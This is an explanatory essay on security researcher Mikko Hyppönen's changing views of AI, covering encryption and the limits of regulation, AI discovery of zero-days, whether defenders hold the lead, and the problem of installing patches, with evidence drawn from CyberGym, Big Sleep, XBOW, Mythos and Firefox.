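Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, raised an objection at SPHERE24 that applies to much of this, although ITPro does not report that she aimed it at Hyppönen. She argued that people readily treat machines as living things. In one of her experiments, groups of five played with a robot that imitated pain. Afterwards, nobody would hit it with a hammer until she threatened all the robots. She said the same habit leads people to picture AI as a brain. Today's AI is not like a human brain, and the comparison encourages people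 to assume that machines will or should replace them.

Hyppönen was open to Darling's criticism when he compared AI to children and predicted that people would become the "second most intelligent being" on the planet. That phrase ranks people and machines on a single scale. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it is hard to say what event would prove him right. Darling's criticism weakens the argument about self-improvement less, because that argument does not require the machine to resemble a person. An AI unlike a human brain might even be harder to predict.

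### "We Can't Uninvent Things"

Hyppönen's SPHERE24 keynote was about living with technology that also does harm. He argued that every technological revolution brings problems along with its benefits, and that nobody can choose only the benefits or take an invention back. He made this argument most fully in Melbourne in November 2024, when he repeated it at a conference and explained it on On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli.

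His best example was strong encryption, which protects everyone's messages, including those of terrorists. A government could outlaw it and remove it from every browser and messaging app, but criminals would ignore the law, and anyone could find the method in a library's mathematics books.

He was less fond of Tor, a network that hides who its users are. It helps people in dictatorships reach the open internet, but it also hosts drug markets and sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen files. He thought it had caused more trouble than good. Blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, runs on mathematics, and "math doesn't care about your laws and regulations". Governments can regulate only the exchanges where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

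The comparison with AI works for ideas and for open models that people have already downloaded. At the Nordic Business Forum he had traced today's AI to a 2017 research paper, "Attention Is All You Need", and nobody can make the world forget it.

The comparison with encryption works badly for models that nobody has trained yet. A good programmer can build strong encryption from a textbook, but cannot train a leading language model on a laptop. Hyppönen came close to saying so himself. ITPro reported that he held up an Nvidia H100, an AI processor, on stage and called it the real factor behind the boom. He had told Forcepoint that Microsoft bought such processors by the tens of thousands, and that it was easier to put a man on the Moon than to make the most advanced chips. Governments can regulate scarce chips and large data centres, much as they regulate cryptocurrency exchanges. How fast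 companies should build the next model, and under what rules, is still an open question even though nobody can uninvent AI.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, had rejected a similar comparison three months before SPHERE24. She argued that it is a mistake to see the present as a repeat of the 1990s fight over government control of encryption, because the threat now comes from an economy built on personal data, surveillance and AI, according to NDSS Symposium's *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024). Encryption mostly gave power to individuals, while AI gives much of it to the companies that own the data and the computers. Hyppönen had made a related point at SPHERE23, saying that society should not leave AI to big technology companies. In ITPro's report of the 2024 keynote, he presented the task as learning to live with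 the downsides and reduce them.

### How much his tone changed

Coverage of SPHERE24 could leave readers with opposite impressions. The Stack reported that Hyppönen considered fears about deepfaked executives overblown for now and wanted to "calm down" the hype about AI attacks. SC Magazine UK ran the headline "Offensive AI Attack Capabilities Increasing to Unknown Levels" and wrote of a revolution beyond human control.

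The undated SC Magazine UK article probably comes from the same event, because its points about deepfakes, automated malware and zero-days closely match those in Computable's report. The article may describe "The State of the Net", a press briefing WithSecure scheduled for the morning of 28 May, because it includes a review of ten years of attacks that is missing from accounts of the keynote.

If the date is right, the reporters' emphasis differed more than Hyppönen's message did. Both outlets reported that he doubted claims about how dangerous deepfakes had been so far but expected them to get worse. SC Magazine UK put the warning in its headline and mentioned his doubts only deep in the article, while The Stack's headline was about his doubts.

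Heise online asked Hyppönen why he sounded less pessimistic than the year before about the effect of freely available models on society. He replied that he heard fewer people worry about AI "going crazy", and that containment and "targeting" (probably a mistranslation of "alignment") were important but not "short-term issues". He added that he was not very concerned about this. His answer addressed runaway AI rather than the open models he had been asked about, which still worried him.

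His statements of January and May 2024 agree on timing. In January he expected superintelligence in his lifetime but not that year, and something that may be decades away is not a short-term issue. The statements differ in how much the danger concerned him. In January he called the possible downside "bigger than anything ever", and a danger that large would deserve concern even if it were far off. The reasons he gave heise online do not explain the change. Talking less about a danger does not reduce it, and he said in the same interview that AI development was still speeding up, which should bring superintelligence closer.

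He also became more sceptical about the market, but not about the technology. In mid-2023 he told ITWeb Brainstorm that the AI revolution "might be bigger" than the internet revolution, and in January 2024 he told TNW that it would be. In Melbourne he said that people overestimate the speed of such revolutions and underestimate their size, and that the world was in the middle of an AI bubble. He guessed that Nvidia's share price would not reach its 2024 peak again in the next 25 years, but it did so in 2025.

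His employer may have influenced the new emphasis. The launch of WithSecure's generative AI feature made SPHERE24 a bad time to frighten customers about AI in general. He still stressed dangers such as automated malware and zero-days, which security companies sell protection against. He was calmer about runaway AI and deepfakes of executives, for which he had no product to offer. This pattern may be a coincidence, since he also had good evidence that deepfake attacks on companies were rare.

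## Finding unknown software flaws, and whether AI favours defenders

Hyppönen listed AI discovery of zero-days among his five threats for 2024. A program's maker can repair such a flaw if it learns of it first, but an attacker who finds it earlier can break in before a repair exists. By August 2025 he was presenting the same ability mainly as good news, and as a reason to believe defenders had taken the lead.

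### From "not exactly there yet" to "losing count"

In September 2023, Hyppönen gave equal weight to companies and outsiders using AI to find software flaws. According to Nordic Business Forum, he told business leaders in Helsinki that it is "great" when a company uses AI to search its own product for holes and "awful" when somebody else does. He repeated this almost word for word to TNW for an article published in January 2024. "We're not exactly there yet," he added, but he expected AI to get there fairly soon.

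His evidence was a thesis that a student wrote at WithSecure. The student had fully automated the search for a way to go from an ordinary user's rights on a Windows 11 computer to an administrator's, which give control of the whole machine. WithSecure kept the thesis secret because, Hyppönen said, "It was too good." That was probably responsible, but it means outsiders have only his word for the result. It is also unclear from TNW's account whether the program found new flaws or only known weaknesses, which are useful to an intruder but are not zero-day discoveries.

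At RSA Conference 2025, Snyder recorded a podcast with Hyppönen that again covered language models that discover vulnerabilities, as well as AI-powered ransomware gangs. A few months later, at Black Hat in Las Vegas, Hyppönen said of the zero-days that language models had found, "I'm already losing count." IT Brew reported the remark in *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025). He had claimed as early as 2018 that defenders had the upper hand, but now he could cite these zero-days as a specific example of AI helping them.

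### The Black Hat keynote

Hyppönen opened the conference on the morning of 6 August 2025. Black Hat (2025) had announced a talk on the main shifts in cyber-attacks and what would come next, but most of it was history. He started with teenagers who wrote viruses for fun. He thought the biggest turning point came around 2003, when criminals began to make money from malware. "We don't fight viruses anymore," Gonzales quotes him as saying, because malware now almost never spreads by itself. Today's gangs choose targets that can pay and would rather stay out of the news.

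He also said that security is better than ever, although he conceded that it does not feel that way, partly because nobody notices an attack that fails. Hyppönen compares security work to Tetris, the video game in which completed rows vanish and mistakes pile up. As examples of progress, he cited the iPhone and the Xbox, which are so locked down that attackers often try to trick the user instead. He did not blame the user, arguing that a phishing link should never have reached the person who clicked on it, according to WeLiveSecurity (2025), a site run by the security company ESET.

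Near the end of the talk, Hyppönen described AI as "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers". He then told the audience that he was leaving the industry for a defence contractor. SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones* had already reported in June that he was joining Sensofusion, a Helsinki company that makes anti-drone systems, as chief research officer.

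He had explained the move to Thomson, a reporter for The Register. Cybersecurity matters, he said, but it is "a very well understood problem with a lot of players", and with a war in Europe he thought drones were more important. He still worried about autonomous machines, because he expected drones to eventually pick their own targets and decide whether to kill. In *Special Episode with Mikko Hyppönen*, a farewell interview with Carson (2025) at Black Hat, he drew parallels between his old field and the new one.

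His departure from WithSecure makes his optimism a little more credible, since he no longer had its products to sell. IT Brew noted that some of the others at the conference who celebrated AI's early wins for defenders worked for companies that design AI defences.

Accounts of the talk differed. Grunwald, writing for heise, called it optimistic but devoted most of the article to new attacks that other speakers had demonstrated. Gonzales found the ending "hopeful, if nuanced". ESET's writer left out the claim about AI and worried instead that companies which see no attacks will cut their security budgets until the attacks return. Halcyon's *Ransomware* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells protection against ransomware, reported a blunt warning that current attacks may be nothing compared with what is coming. Defenders could be ahead in 2025 and still face worse attacks later, so Halcyon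 may have reported him accurately, but the post omits his claim that security is better than ever.

The wider industry was split as well. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), one camp thought criminals lacked the money and computing power to build serious AI tools, so defenders had time to build theirs. The other thought criminals were already using open models to look for zero-days and write malware. The camps differed mainly in how much they expected the models to improve over the next year.

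### What the models had found by August 2025

IT Brew backed up Hyppönen's remark about losing count with two pieces of research. One was the University of California, Berkeley's CyberGym, which was mainly a test of AI systems. IT Brew described it as having found 15 unknown flaws in 188 large open-source code bases, which makes it sound like a search of those code bases.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs, had found these flaws, and the developers had repaired them. For each flaw, an agent received the unrepaired code and a short description, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. An attempt counted as successful if the input triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the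 repaired one. The task is hard because the programs are large, with a median of about 387,000 lines of code. The best combination of agent and model succeeded in 11.9% of cases, mostly the simpler ones.

This work produced the 15 zero-days indirectly. A small share of the agents' inputs also crashed the newest version of a program, and the researchers had to sort through those crashes by hand. They found 15 undisclosed flaws and two more that had been disclosed but not fixed. A crash does not prove that an attacker could break in. But Google's service tests these projects all the time, so the agents found flaws that years of ordinary automated testing had apparently missed.

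The other research was from Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days. In November 2024 it reported that an AI agent, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown flaw. Project Zero had developed Big Sleep with Google DeepMind, according to Sandra Joyce's *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*.

Schneier on Security has better evidence than these sixteen flaws for Hyppönen's remark about losing count. An AI agent from the company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months and reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. In August 2025, the seven teams in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing.

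So AI was finding many flaws. It is harder to tell from these counts whether defenders were ahead, because researchers publish the flaws they find and attackers hide theirs. But Google did not report the first zero-day exploit (a working attack on an unknown flaw) that attackers had made with AI until 2026, so on the public record Hyppönen was right about the summer of 2025.

It was unclear how long defenders' lead would last, since an agent that finds flaws works equally well for attackers and defenders. In an interview published by Google Cloud, the security writer Bruce Schneier was asked which side would gain a net advantage from AI. He predicted "an arms race for several years".

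### From a found flaw to a safer computer

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has written a patch and users have installed it. Hyppönen's examples covered only finding flaws. Writing the patch is often a small job for someone who knows the program, and the median patch in CyberGym changed seven lines in a single file. Getting the patch installed is much harder, because it depends on millions of people and companies the maker does not control.

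Publishing the patch also creates a new danger for anyone who is slow to install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a patch shows attackers how to find the flaw it repairs. Much of the harm comes from these public flaws, called N-days. An attacker can therefore exploit flaws that a defender's AI discovered, and a language model that reads code well can help the attacker do it.

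Rob Joyce, who formerly led the US National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, bluntly disagreed with the optimists. At a Google security conference in September 2025, he rejected the theory that defenders would find and patch everything first because "we suck at patching", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Google and other large technology companies might manage it, he argued, but much software is old, unsupported or has nobody who can install a patch. He expected such software to become the biggest source of risk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025). He also described XBOW, the optimists' success story, as an agent that "jiggles every doorknob, everywhere, constantly".

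Rob Joyce saw the same progress as Hyppönen, but their views moved in opposite directions. In 2024 Joyce told people at RSA Conference not to worry about a "zero-day AI armageddon". A year later he told Lyons, another reporter for The Register, that he was increasingly worried. He expected AI to become good at finding bugs in 2025 and to be developing exploits that year or the next.

Grunwald's report from Black Hat contains a good example of Joyce's problem. Researchers there had found serious flaws in AirPlay, Apple's system for streaming to loudspeakers and other devices. They used the flaws to take over a loudspeaker and, from there, break into a car radio. Apple worked with the researchers and quickly repaired its own products. But more than 800 AirPlay devices from Asian manufacturers did not get the same quick repair, and many car radios no longer get updates at all.

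Hyppönen had held up the iPhone and the Xbox as progress, and he was right that they have become much harder to attack. Each is controlled by one rich company that can send a patch to every customer, so AI that finds flaws makes such products safer. The same AI may well make products like the loudspeaker and the car radio, which are the kind Hyppönen's law is about, more dangerous.

#### Who agreed with him

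Jason Haddix, chief executive of Arcanum Information Security, agreed with Hyppönen. He told the Black Hat audience that the scale AI brings should help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have enormous amounts of code and infrastructure to protect and too few people to do it. His reasoning holds up well for searching code.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, expected AI to help defenders in a different way, by quickly shutting down compromised accounts and sending malicious code for review. This partly answers Rob Joyce, since a fast response can limit the damage on an unpatched machine. But she added that "it'll take a while for us to trust that", and the tools on show were also unfinished. Microsoft had just presented Project Ire, a prototype that takes a file apart to decide whether it is malicious. Axios reported that it detected only 24% of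 malicious files.

Ian Paterson, chief executive of the security company Plurilock, said attackers had the advantage because they "don't have a compliance department slowing them down". His example was phishing, which has little to do with zero-days, but his point applies even better to patches. A hospital has to make sure that an update will not stop its equipment from working, a concern attackers don't have.

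### Flaw-finding and patching in 2026

Hyppönen looked back on 2025 with Snyder (2026) in *Mikko Hypponen of Sensofusion*, where they discussed the damage from the break-in at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. It stopped production for six weeks and cost an estimated £1.5 billion. Hyppönen argued that such events had turned cybersecurity from the protection of computers into the protection of society. On another podcast, with the malware researcher Eddy Willems, he said that the biggest change was in "who is behind the attacks" and not in technology. This fits oddly with his statement at Black Hat that AI was the biggest technological revolution he had seen, unless by the biggest change he meant only the biggest so far.

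In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions thousands of discoveries, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. The model also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Rob Joyce had correctly forecast that AI would soon develop exploits.

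Firefox is also the best example in support of Hyppönen's view. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that the team used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150. Mozilla was able to search before most attackers could, had people working on repairs around the clock, and could ship the fixes in an ordinary browser update. *For the first time in 30 years, cybersecurity defenders might actually be winning*, a post by another security vendor, Upwind, said that the release of Mythos supported what Hyppönen had said at Black Hat. But it warned that the defenders' lead would be short, citing work by the company AISLE to replicate the results.

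Microsoft's customers had a harder time. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) presented an AI system that had found 16 flaws in Windows, which the company then fixed. In July, Microsoft announced in *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) that it would do more of this searching, because finding flaws before attackers can use them is the fastest way to protect customers. The same month, it released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities, a record. Organisations may now have only hours to install a patch, rather than days or weeks, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

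Companies with long lists of patches have traditionally installed the urgent ones and left the rest for later. AI makes this riskier because, according to Microsoft's *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*, models can chain several less severe flaws into one complete attack. A patch that looked unimportant may therefore matter. In April, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had already reported an industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. Later that month, Google's Sandra Joyce spoke of "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

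Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can also fix the flaws they find. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Berkeley benchmark, agents must discover a flaw, prove that it exists and write the patch. The new test uses 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects. It does not cover installing the patch, the step that worried Rob Joyce.

The NCSC officials said the attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, which suggests that Hyppönen had identified the right weak point. The attackers did not need to find zero-days before defenders did, because so many systems were already open to them. His claim therefore still holds fairly well for products like Firefox, but poorly for organisations that cannot keep up with their patches.

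In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. If a proof rules out a type of flaw in a library, attackers cannot find that type there, however good their AI becomes. But a proof covers only the properties someone chose to state, and where Claude had to repair a library first, the programs that use it still need the repaired version.
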